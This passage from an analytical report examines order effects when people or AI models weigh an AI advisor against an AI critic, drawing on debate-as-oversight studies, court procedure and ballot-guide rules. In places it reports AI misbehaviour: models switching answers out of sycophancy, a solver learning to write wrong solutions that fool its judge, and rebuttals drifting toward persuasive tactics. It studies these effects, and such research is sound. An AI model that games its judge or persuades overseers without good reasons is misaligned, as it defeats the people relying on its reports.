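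Some research on people and AI varies order, but not the order of an advisor and a critic. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) varied whether people saw a single AI's stronger or weaker session first. This order had no clear effect on how often people later agreed with the AI. Experiments on AI debates swap the speaking order, but both debaters have assigned sides, so neither is an advisor that people consulted for a recommendation.

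In the closest substitute, the product experiment by Wang and colleagues, the AI summary had less influence when it came after the customer reviews, but the reviews had about as much influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the customers. If an AI critic behaved like the AI summary, it would have less influence when it came second, and displacement would be a smaller danger than the research on recency suggests.

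But an AI critic might not have the same effect as the summary. The critic replies to another AI, which the summary didn't do. Participants in the summary study also had human reviews, which they said they found more helpful, while people who hear a critic have no such human alternative. Wang and colleagues also found that people often underestimated how much the AI summary had influenced them, which is another reason not to rely on what managers say about a critic's effect.

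## People judging debates between AI systems

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debates with human judges provide the nearest data on how speaking order affects people who hear AI systems dispute each other's cases.

Besides having assigned sides, debates differ from the clinic because each speaker in the experiments is right about half the time, whereas a useful advisor is right more often.

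### Detective stories with a known culprit

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* built its debates from four short detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each AI took three turns, first describing the case, then making its accusation, then giving a rebuttal. The analysis covers 369 people, who each read one debate without seeing the original story and chose a side once, at the end.

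These judges chose the right side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people whose debates contained no deliberately manipulated rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%. Taken at face value, this is a large primacy effect, even though the second speaker always had the last word.

That last word was weak, though, because the rules barred new evidence from the rebuttals, and each rebuttal answered a summary of the opposing claim that the researchers had fixed in advance, not the opponent's text. The passport objection in the holiday example and Kovařík and Carey's last-mover advantage both depend on revealing a new fact after seeing the other side's case, which the second debater in the detective stories couldn't do. A real critic can read the advisor's case and then mention the patient records for the first time.

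A primacy effect is plausible here. The debates were roughly 600 to 800 words long, and the judges decided once. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy under these conditions if the material is simple. The judges also learned the facts of the case from the first speaker's opening, much as the clinic manager first learns about the booking software from the advisor.

### One speaking order per story

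The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. The researchers describe the order as balanced, which is true across the four stories, but no story appeared in both orders. The comparison of 63% with 41% therefore also compares two stories with two different stories.

The next table takes accuracy by story from an appendix, which covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and adds two rough measures of each story's difficulty. The stories come from a website where readers of the full text vote on whether each suspect is guilty. The fourth column shows the real culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two debated suspects. The last column shows how many of six AI models chose the right side after reading the unmanipulated debate.

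| Story | True side spoke | People who chose it | Website readers' votes | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the last two stories, even though they had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the supposed order effect, so differences between stories could easily have produced the whole effect.

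The reported significance level (p < .001) doesn't help show that order mattered, because it was calculated from the 369 judgements without accounting for which story each person read. For this question there are only four data points, one for each story. If order had no effect and the researchers had assigned the orders to the stories at random, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the true side spoke first in exactly the two easiest debates.

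But neither check suggests that the last two stories were harder. Website readers did slightly better on them, with an average vote share of 72%, compared with 68% on the first two. The AI models chose the right side in 8 of 12 readings when that side spoke second and in 5 of 12 when it spoke first. If the debates in the last two stories had simply made a poor case for the truth, we might expect the models to have struggled too.

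Both checks are weak. The website readers had the full story, but the judges had only what two AI debaters chose to tell them, and a good clue can become less convincing when retold. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the solution depends on marks that a guest's heels left in the carpet. Judges who based their decision on physical evidence got that story right 85% of the time, while the others got it right 25% of the time. Judges of *The Missing Briefcase* had almost no physical evidence and mostly had to compare the manners of two train porters. There were only 24 model readings, and the models may have had an order preference of their own, since they chose the second speaker in 15 of them.

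The first-speaker advantage may well be real, but the experiment can't establish it, and its size is unknown. The study also reports that people chose the side with manipulated rhetoric 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This result has the same flaw, so it doesn't provide separate support. If the first speaker had the easier case to make in most of the stories, people would choose that speaker more often whichever side was manipulated.

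Running the same four stories with the speaking order reversed would settle most of this. About 77 people per order would be enough to detect a 22-point effect, based on the earlier sample-size formula.

### Rhetoric helped the second speaker

The experiment mainly tested rhetoric. In most debates, the researchers had one side's accusation and rebuttal rewritten to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which here means returning repeatedly to one fact from the opening. These rewrites moved judgements towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average. None of the four types had a statistically significant effect on its own, including anchoring, which had an estimated effect of 9.2 points. The average covers only rewrites that the researchers kept because they had moved at least one AI model in the intended direction and none in the other.

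The average hides a difference between the two speakers:

| Whose rhetoric the researchers manipulated | People who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither | 71% |
| The first speaker's | 67% |
| The second speaker's | 50% |

Compared with the untouched debates, manipulation seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. The fixed speaking orders can't explain this, because all three rows draw on the same four stories. The 71% figure comes from only 72 people and could be off by about 10 points, so the first speaker may have gained a little. Still, if an advisor does benefit from going first, a critic might cancel that benefit by writing at greater length or in more technical language, without having better reasons.

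People were poor at spotting the manipulation. About 55% reported noticing biased argument in the manipulated debates, and 49% did in the unmanipulated ones. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but people were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

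### Debate compared with a single advocate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a design that could properly measure an order effect. Two AI debaters argued over pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether an exascale computer already exists. The debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, and the researchers then made a second version of every debate with the two sides' texts swapped.

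Of the 507 people in five experiments, 92 chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again without further discussion. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after.

Carro and colleagues break their human results down by what people believed beforehand, not by the order in which they read the two sides. They report order effects only for AI judges. They also don't say how many people saw each order, so it's impossible to tell from the human results whether the first or last speaker had an advantage.

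The comparison between debate and the single advocate is also uncertain, because the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. The gap between the final figures, 57.6% and 48.8%, could be due to chance in groups of this size. Another 232 people judged a debate on their own before discussing it with others. Adding them to the first 92 gives a smaller rise, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

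*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. In it, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. The debaters took turns over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them after each round. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the AI systems said anything to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single advocate, across 448 sessions of each kind.

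The next table, calculated from both studies' published results, shows how often people changed their answer, depending on whether they started out right or wrong.

| | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (324 people) | 16% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, single advocate (80 people) | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate (448 sessions) | 15% | 45% |
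| Rahman and colleagues, single advocate (448 sessions) | 31% | 46% |

Debate corrected mistaken people about as often as a single advocate did, but it misled far fewer of those who were already right. The second debater seems to have helped mainly by protecting people from a persuasive opponent who was wrong, which is what designers hope a critic will do.

### What these gains say about displacement

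The gains are evidence against the simplest form of displacement, in which people always adopt the last speaker's answer. If the true side comes last in half of the debates, people who do this will be right half the time, no better than people who always believe a single advocate that is right half the time. Half of these followers who started right would also end up wrong. Only 15% or 16% of all the people who started right did, so at most about a third of them can have been blindly following the last speaker. The same limit applies to people who always follow the first speaker.

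A subtler order effect could still be large. In both studies, about 26% of judgements changed after the debate. Suppose each side came last equally often and every one of those changes happened because of the order. If $s$ is the share of judgements that changed, then

$$|\text{order effect}| \le 2s$$

The factor of two arises because recency causes changes only when the last speaker disagrees with what the judge already thought, which is half of the debates. With $s$ at 26%, the limit is about 52 percentage points. An accuracy of 70% could mean that people were right 70% of the time in both orders, or that they were right 81% of the time when the truth came last and 59% when it came first. In the second case, debate would beat a single advocate, but the order would still change at least 22 decisions in 100.

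A gain over a single advocate shows that hearing both sides helps on average, but not that people gave the two sides equal weight. Rahman and colleagues don't split their main results by speaking order either. Their judges could also question whichever side had gone unanswered, which the clinic manager can't do if the advisor has already finished.

Carro and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could probably check the order effect without a new experiment. The 92 people in the main debate condition are only enough to detect a gap of about 29 points or more. Using all 324 people who judged a debate alone, somebody could detect a gap of about 16 points if roughly equal numbers saw each order.

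There is also a reason not to apply these gains directly to an advisor and a critic. The single advocate in these experiments was wrong about half the time, which makes it an easy opponent to beat. In the COVID-19 experiment, people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the lone advocate was right and 37% when it was wrong. For an advocate that is right a share $a$ of the time, this implies

$$\text{accuracy with one advocate} \approx 84\,a + 37\,(1-a)$$

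in per cent. This equals the 70% that people achieved after a debate when $a$ is about 0.7. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time if they heard it alone, so adding an equally persuasive opponent would make their decisions worse, even with no order effect at all.

The calculation assumes that people treat a reliable advisor the same way they treated an advocate that was wrong half the time. If the manager knew the advisor's record, they would probably trust it more, with or without a critic, and the critic might do less harm than these figures suggest.

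## AI models judging opposed arguments

Sometimes the decision-maker is an AI model. The clinic could let a model approve routine purchases after it reads the advisor's and the critic's arguments, and developers already use models to grade other models' answers and judge debates. Order effects in models therefore matter even if people don't share them.

Order effects are also easier to measure in models than in people. A model can start each run with no record of the last one, so researchers can give it the same two texts in both orders and count the individual verdicts that change. People tend to remember a case they have already judged, so most experiments with them can only compare group averages.

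### A challenge in conversation or two answers side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the same counterargument is more persuasive to a model as a follow-up challenge than when shown next to the answer it disputes. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on everyday reasoning, logic, medicine and other academic subjects, and kept only those that another model had answered differently. The original answer was right in about half of these cases, and the rival answer was right in the rest.

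In the conversation version, a model gave its answer, and the user then presented the rival answer with its full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the side-by-side version, the model got the question and both answers in one message and was asked to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often each model chose the rival answer.

| Model | As a follow-up challenge | Side by side |
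|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |

The follow-up did better with every model except GPT-4o mini, although the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini weren't statistically significant.

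Kim and Khashabi also compared how often models corrected a wrong answer with how often they abandoned a right one. The gap between the two rates, which they call the correction rate, was 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 points for the follow-up. Because about half of the original answers were right, accuracy rose by only about half as much. If the original answer is right in a share $a$ of the disagreements, the averages across the eight models imply

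$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 56\,(1-a) - 31\,a \quad \text{(side by side)}$$

$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx 66\,(1-a) - 45\,a \quad \text{(follow-up)}$$

in percentage points. Side-by-side judging breaks even when the original answer is right in 64% of the disagreements, and the follow-up when it is right in 60%. If an advisor were right in 80% of its disagreements with a critic, accuracy in those cases would fall by about 14 points side by side and 23 points with the follow-up. This assumes that the models would react to a better advisor in the same way.

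The follow-up won more often when it included more of its reasoning: 56% of the time with all of it, 43% with half cut out, and 24% with only the answer. But when the user simply wrote that the answer should be a particular letter, the models accepted it 85% of the time, and the correction rate fell to 17 points. The bare assertion was more persuasive than the full argument, which is a clear example of displacement.

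It isn't clear how much of this comes from order. The follow-up came from a user, and developers train models to be helpful to users, so the comparison mixes the effect of speaking last with deference to the user. Suttle and Lillis (2026) partly separated the two in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Models first decided difficult court cases from the facts alone. They then read an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh conversation or as a user's reply to their decision.

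Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, changed its decision in 11% of the fresh conversations and 55% of the replies. The argument came last and went unanswered in both conditions, so its position can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. GPT-5.1, with medium reasoning, changed its decision less often in the replies (11%) than in the fresh conversations (17%). If the clinic used a model to approve purchases, the model's decisions might depend on whether the software presented the critic's objections as a document to assess or as a message from the user.

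### When the second debater can reply

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In the sequential debates each side took three turns, and the second debater saw what the first had just written. Each of the six pairings of debaters produced 290 verdicts, and in five pairings the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so order could change fewer of the verdicts.

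The researchers couldn't swap the texts afterwards, so the result combines the effects of the second debater's unanswered final turn and its extra chance to reply.

The result may also partly reflect which side the second debater argued. The opening debater chose its side, and the second took the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own earlier answers. Openers often switched to that judge's side, so second debaters often argued the side the opener had originally preferred. The actual judge had no such views and had instructions to be objective. On a given question, it picked the same side in about 86% of debates, whichever models were arguing. If it tended to agree with the debaters' original answers, the second debaters often had the easier case.

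The researchers also ran simultaneous debates with the same judge and questions, and showed the judge each debate in both orders. Their published data could show how much of the second debater's advantage remains when neither debater gets an extra reply.

### Fixed texts in both orders

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study of human and model judges used only simultaneous debates and found the opposite bias in three small open models. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement when their instructions gave them a correct general belief about the topic.

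| Judge | True side first | True side second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.9% | 96.0% |

The small models also did better with the true side first when their instructions gave them a false belief. When the instructions gave no belief, Llama was right 83% of the time in one order and 42% in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

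These gaps are much larger than most order effects in people, but some of the primacy may come from labels. The researchers measured the small models' beliefs by how strongly they preferred "Statement 1" to "Statement 2". If the label "Statement 1" always went with the argument shown first, a bias towards that label would look the same as a bias towards the first argument.

Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of fixed texts. Their 15 cases came from appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. AI advocates wrote an argument for each party without seeing the other side's argument. Then 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different reasoning settings, decided who should win. For the order test, they used only trials that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 as advocates.

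Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning. Eight set-ups had a consistent bias, three towards the first party and five towards the second. With reasoning switched on, even the two Qwen3 models differed, with the smaller favouring the first party and the larger favouring the second.

Two of the judges show how much an average can hide:

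| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order | Changes favouring the first party | Changes favouring the second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 30% | 28% |
| Mistral Small | 35% | 3% | 32% |

The last two columns are calculated from how often each model chose the first party overall. GPT-5-nano has almost no average order effect, yet more than half of its verdicts changed.

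Some of these verdicts would have changed without any swap, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. To allow for this, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its most common verdict when it read no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget did so 92% of the time. Two separate runs could then disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, which is more than the 11% that changed when the parties swapped places. So there is no clear evidence that order affected Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget, two runs would disagree by chance in at most 6% of cases, but 18% changed after the swap. For GPT-5-nano, the chance figure is at most 40%, and 58% changed. A better check would be to rerun each prompt with the arguments in the same order.

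### GPT and people on the same criminal cases

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the six Polish cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had used. Each model rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 separate runs. In half the conditions, it also gave a rating after the first part of the evidence. The next table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

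| | One rating, at the end | Also a rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

People and both models showed recency, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. The individual figures are rough because the mix of cases varied slightly between conditions, but the researchers still found a clear order effect in each model after adjusting for the cases.

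GPT-4o looks similar to people in this table, but the halfway rating affected them differently. In people, the halfway rating strengthened the effect of the evidence they read second, lowering the final rating when that evidence was exonerating and raising it when it was incriminating. The halfway rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders.

Bessis and colleagues also tested three changes to the instructions, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about 0.3 points but had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased GPT-5.2's order effect by about 0.4 points. The legal expert instruction didn't reliably change the order effect in either model, and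 none of the three instructions removed it. The researchers didn't test the common technique of asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering, because that would have interfered with the test of halfway ratings.

### Agents that influence each other

In some systems, several AI agents discuss a question and then vote, with no separate judge. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one discuss questions over four rounds. The stronger model spoke either before or after both weaker ones. They tested ten combinations of models on about 800 difficult multiple-choice questions.

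When the two sides had given different answers on their own and the group settled on one of them, that answer was the stronger model's 79.8% of the time if the stronger model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The groups' accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4% respectively.

Speaking last was a disadvantage here because the last speaker could also be swayed. It had read two other answers, which were often identical, before giving its own. Some of the 21-point gap may come from being outnumbered rather than from order. Xu and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that rearranged viewpoints agents had written independently. The viewpoints placed later had more influence.

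A critic might start from the advisor's estimate, as the defence lawyers seemed to start from the prosecutor's demand. In Xu and colleagues' study, the stronger model gave up its own answer more often after reading the others. An assigned critic can't just agree with the advisor, but it could still concede too much. Instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable raised its success rate from the last position by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. A similar instruction might help a critic keep to its own estimate.

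The advantage of going first may not last in every kind of discussion. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. The first speaker's politics shifted everyone's early statements, but the agents' attitudes in their closing remarks tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

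### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Could the later speaker answer the earlier one? | Who gained from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku judging | Yes, and had the last word | Second speaker |
| Simultaneous debates, small open models judging | Only points from earlier rounds | First speaker |
| Simultaneous debates, Claude Sonnet 4 judging | Only points from earlier rounds | Neither, detectably |
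| Court cases, 20 judge set-ups | No | First in 3, second in 5, no consistent bias in 12 |
| Criminal evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | No | Evidence read last |
| Group discussion and vote | Yes | First speaker |

Later speakers could reply in both the sequential debates and the group discussions, but they gained an advantage only in the debates, where a separate judge decided. The chance to reply therefore doesn't explain the pattern by itself. In the group discussions, the later speaker was also one of the models being persuaded, and the first answer could influence everything it wrote.

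The choice of model matters at least as much. All 20 set-ups received the same court-case texts, yet they showed biases in both directions. A company that relies on a model to weigh an advisor against a critic would have to test that model with the settings and layout it plans to use, and test again after an upgrade.

### From models to people

The most direct reason for caution is that people and models reacted differently to the same debates in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. The debates made people more accurate, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% when it was given no belief. People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right, whereas Gemma remained almost certain even when its accuracy fell.

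Even where models and people show similar results, the causes may differ. A model doesn't tire while reading a prompt of this length, and it can still read the first argument when it answers. These experiments had no equivalent of the week's delay that changed the order effect in Miller and Campbell's trial. A model may also give in because a user has challenged it, but that wouldn't explain why a clinic manager gives in to an AI critic, since the manager is the user.

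Running the model many times doesn't solve this problem, because the 720 ratings from GPT-4o are closer to 720 answers from one participant than to answers from 720 people. More runs would give a more precise estimate of GPT-4o's order effect on those six cases, but they wouldn't show how much clinic managers differ from one another or which way most of them lean.

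## Giving both sides an equal right of reply

Letting the advisor answer the critic would remove any advantage the critic gets from going unanswered, but it would also give the advisor the last word, and the manager would have read two messages in favour of the software and one against it. If the critic then answered again, it would once more go unanswered.

Later rounds might matter less, because both systems run out of things to say. The belief-adjustment model gives a rough idea of how much less. In the earlier worked example, the manager's belief ended at 0.32 when the critic spoke last and 0.68 when the advisor did, a gap of 36 points. Suppose each system then adds a reply half as strong as its opening message. With the critic last, the manager's belief rises from 0.32 to 0.52, then falls to 0.37, and the gap between the two orders shrinks to 27 points. If the replies are as strong as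 the openings, the gap grows to 42 points. In this model, then, an extra round helps only if the replies are weaker than the openings, which is a reason to keep them short and bar new evidence from them.

### Three formats for the clinic's decision

Suppose each system gets 500 words for its opening case and 250 for a reply, and the manager reads 250 words a minute.

The simplest format adds a single reply by the advisor. The advisor answers the critic's objections by saying that the supplier will move the records and that support is cheap, and then the manager decides. The advisor now has both of the critic's former advantages, because it speaks last and its reply goes unanswered. If support is in fact expensive, the critic has no chance to say so. The advisor has also written 60% of the text.

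With paired replies in sequence, the advisor replies to the critic and the critic then answers that reply, so both systems get the same number of turns and words. But the critic still speaks last, and the advisor can answer only the critic's opening statement. If the critic saves its best objection for the final turn, the advisor gains very little from its reply.

With simultaneous final replies, both systems read the opening cases and then write their replies without seeing each other's. Neither may introduce new evidence. The critic should also write its opening knowing only which option the advisor recommends. Otherwise it can answer the advisor's case twice, while the advisor can answer the critic's only once.

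| Format | Who is heard last? | What goes unanswered? | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, then critic | Critic | The critic's whole case | 4 minutes |
| Single reply by the advisor | Advisor | The advisor's reply | 5 minutes |
| Paired replies in sequence | Critic | The critic's reply | 6 minutes |
| Simultaneous final replies | Depends on the layout | Both replies | 6 minutes |

None of these formats removes the critic's third advantage, that its message is negative. The advisor can dispute an objection about patient records, but the manager has still read it.

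Two extra minutes per request adds an hour for a manager with 30 purchase requests. Real replies may take people longer than their length suggests. In a pilot for an experiment in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the better-performing half of the readers took a median of 73 seconds to judge a question from two opposed arguments, and another 56 seconds after reading a counterargument to each. Managers under time pressure might skim everything to make time for the replies, and skimming also affects which message persuades them.

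The ban on new evidence has a drawback too. In the holiday example from Irving and colleagues, a strict ban would have kept the traveller from hearing about the expedited passport. It would probably be better to let both systems exchange facts first and ban new evidence only in the closing replies.

### How courts and elections end the exchange

English criminal procedure separates these two stages. *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020*, since replaced by the *Criminal Procedure Rules 2025*, set out the sequence for a defendant who pleads not guilty. The prosecution presents its evidence, then the defendant does. Either side may then introduce further evidence if it is admissible at that point, for example because it rebuts the other side's evidence. The closing speeches come next. The prosecutor may make final representations if the defendant has a lawyer, if the defendant has called another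 witness about the facts, or if the court allows it. The defendant may then make final representations without having to meet any such condition.

So the English rules give the defendant the last word instead of trying to equalise it. But the court may let a party add evidence or argument after its turn has passed, as long as the jury hasn't retired to consider its verdict. A clinic could copy this by letting the manager reopen the exchange when a final reply raises something that needs an answer.

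US federal trials end the other way round. *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2015) has the government argue first, the defence reply, and the government rebut. This is the single-reply format, with the prosecutor in the advisor's place. The committee that drafted the rule in 1974 reasoned that defendants should know what the prosecution has argued before they decide whether and how to reply. That reasoning explains why the government goes first, but not why it should also go last.

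A prosecutor who has a rebuttal may be tempted to skip the first argument, let the defence speak, and then make the whole case when nobody can answer it. A congressional committee that approved the rule in 1975 thought that a prosecutor who gives up the first argument also gives up the rebuttal. Wilkinson (2020), a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, applied the same principle in a drug case. The trial court had let the government waive its first argument and keep its rebuttal, and Wilkinson found this wrong because it made it harder for the defendant to answer.

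An AI critic could do much the same with paired replies in sequence, by opening with a mild objection and saving the serious one for the end. It wouldn't need to plan this. If late objections won more often, as Kovařík and Carey's last-mover result suggests they would, a critic trained to win would tend to do it anyway. Limiting final replies to points already raised prevents this.

California's voter guide comes closest to simultaneous final replies. The California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers* (2026) invited arguments of up to 500 words for and against each measure on the November ballot, due on 7 July, and rebuttals of up to 250 words, due on 16 July. According to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 9069*, the state sends each side the other's argument, and each may write one rebuttal. Both rebuttals have the same deadline and no further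 round follows, so neither side can count on seeing the other's rebuttal before writing its own.

One side's text still has to come last. The law requires each rebuttal to directly follow the argument it answers. If the argument in favour comes first, voters read the supporters' argument, the opponents' rebuttal, the opponents' argument, and the supporters' rebuttal, so supporters get both the first and last positions. This is a sensible compromise if nobody knows whether primacy or recency will be stronger, but it gives supporters both advantages if some voters favour the first text they read and others favour the last.

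The code's section on rebuttals does not ban new evidence, so a campaign could make a new claim in its rebuttal and nobody could answer it in the guide.

### Does the extra round improve decisions?

The experiment by Parrish and colleagues used nearly the California format. Sixteen people answered hard multiple-choice questions about short stories, which they had only a few minutes to consult. Professional writers had argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, and a writer then countered each argument without seeing the other counterargument. The writers could introduce new evidence by quoting more passages from the story. Participants answered once after reading the arguments and again after reading the counterarguments. For comparison, they also answered questions with only the quoted passages. They could abstain, and in a later part the researchers penalized guessing more heavily.

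| | Correct at first answer | Correct at second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, weak reason to abstain | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Quotations only, weak reason to abstain | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Arguments, strong reason to abstain | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Quotations only, strong reason to abstain | 63.3% | 66.7% |

The counterarguments made no detectable difference. In the bottom half of the table, accuracy rose almost as much without any arguments as with them, perhaps because people saw more quotations or had a second chance to think. Parrish and several of the same colleagues had already found no benefit from one argument per side in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022).

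With 16 readers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The readers could also check the story themselves, so reading the arguments took time away from a better source. A clinic manager who can read the supplier's contract is in a similar position, but one who has only the two AI texts may need the replies more.

People wrote all the arguments in these studies, which date from before capable AI debaters existed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as both debaters and judges on nine sets of questions. Judges were about equally accurate whether the debaters took sequential or simultaneous turns, and whether each debater had one turn or three. Presenting each question in both orders, with a new debate each time, also made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers concluded that letting the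 second debater make an unanswered rebuttal was unimportant.

That doesn't follow if the concern is which side wins, because average accuracy can hide a large order effect, as it can in the debates that people judged. An advantage for the last speaker helps the true side in one order and hurts it in the other. The judges often favoured one answer position over the other, and more so in debates than when they answered without one. The result is therefore compatible with the second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues reported in 2025.

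In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of a reply by the advisor. They trained an AI model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In this kind of training, the solver can learn to write incorrect solutions that convince the judge. In one version, the judge read only the solution. In another, it also read a critique, which the same model that wrote the solution had learned to write. In a third, the solver could rebut the critique before the judge decided.

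Adding the critique raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy held up as training went on, whereas it declined without a critic. The solver's rebuttal brought no further gain with the usual judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge further.

This suggests that a right of reply is most useful to someone who can't tell a good objection from a bad one. A manager who understands software contracts may see at once that an objection is trivial, while one who doesn't will need the advisor to explain why. But the benefit appeared in a model judging mathematics over a long course of training, and there is little reason to expect the same benefit for a person who reads a single exchange. The rebuttals also relied increasingly on persuasive tactics, so an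 advisor's reply may not explain what is wrong with the objection.

None of these experiments measured whether the extra replies reduce displacement.

### When one side has a weak case

Giving both sides equal turns can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. If the booking software is clearly worth buying, the critic still gets its 750 words, and the manager may take the equal space as a sign that the question is open.

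The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that an equal right of reply can make judges less accurate. In one part, a model argued for the answer it had itself chosen, as an advisor does, either alone or against an opponent with equal turns. On questions about articles that the judge couldn't read, the model had chosen correctly 88% of the time. With an opponent, judges were much better at noticing when the model was wrong and somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right. Because it was usually right, judges were more accurate overall on these questions without the opponent. On the other questions, the opponent made little difference to the strongest judge's accuracy and reduced that of the weaker judges.

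This is the harm done by adding an opponent at all, since nobody tested an opponent with fewer turns. A shorter critique might have caught most of the errors and done less damage. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also suggests that symmetry between the sides doesn't favour the truth by itself. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after it read evenly matched debates, though the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

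A right of reply also doesn't ensure that anyone checks the facts. The California Secretary of State's *About Ballot Arguments* explains that officials can't verify the accuracy of the arguments in the voter guide, and that nobody may change them without a court order. A false claim gets as much space as a true one, and voters have to rely on the other side to use some of its 250 words to correct it.

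One partial answer is to make the reply optional, as it is under the English rules, where each side *may* make final representations. An AI critic told to write 250 words will find something to write about any proposal, so the clinic could allow it to report that it has no serious objection. Kenton and colleagues tried something like this in 2026 with a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that mattered. But the critic's reward still rose with every vote against the solution, so its training still encouraged it to object.

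### When one side argues better

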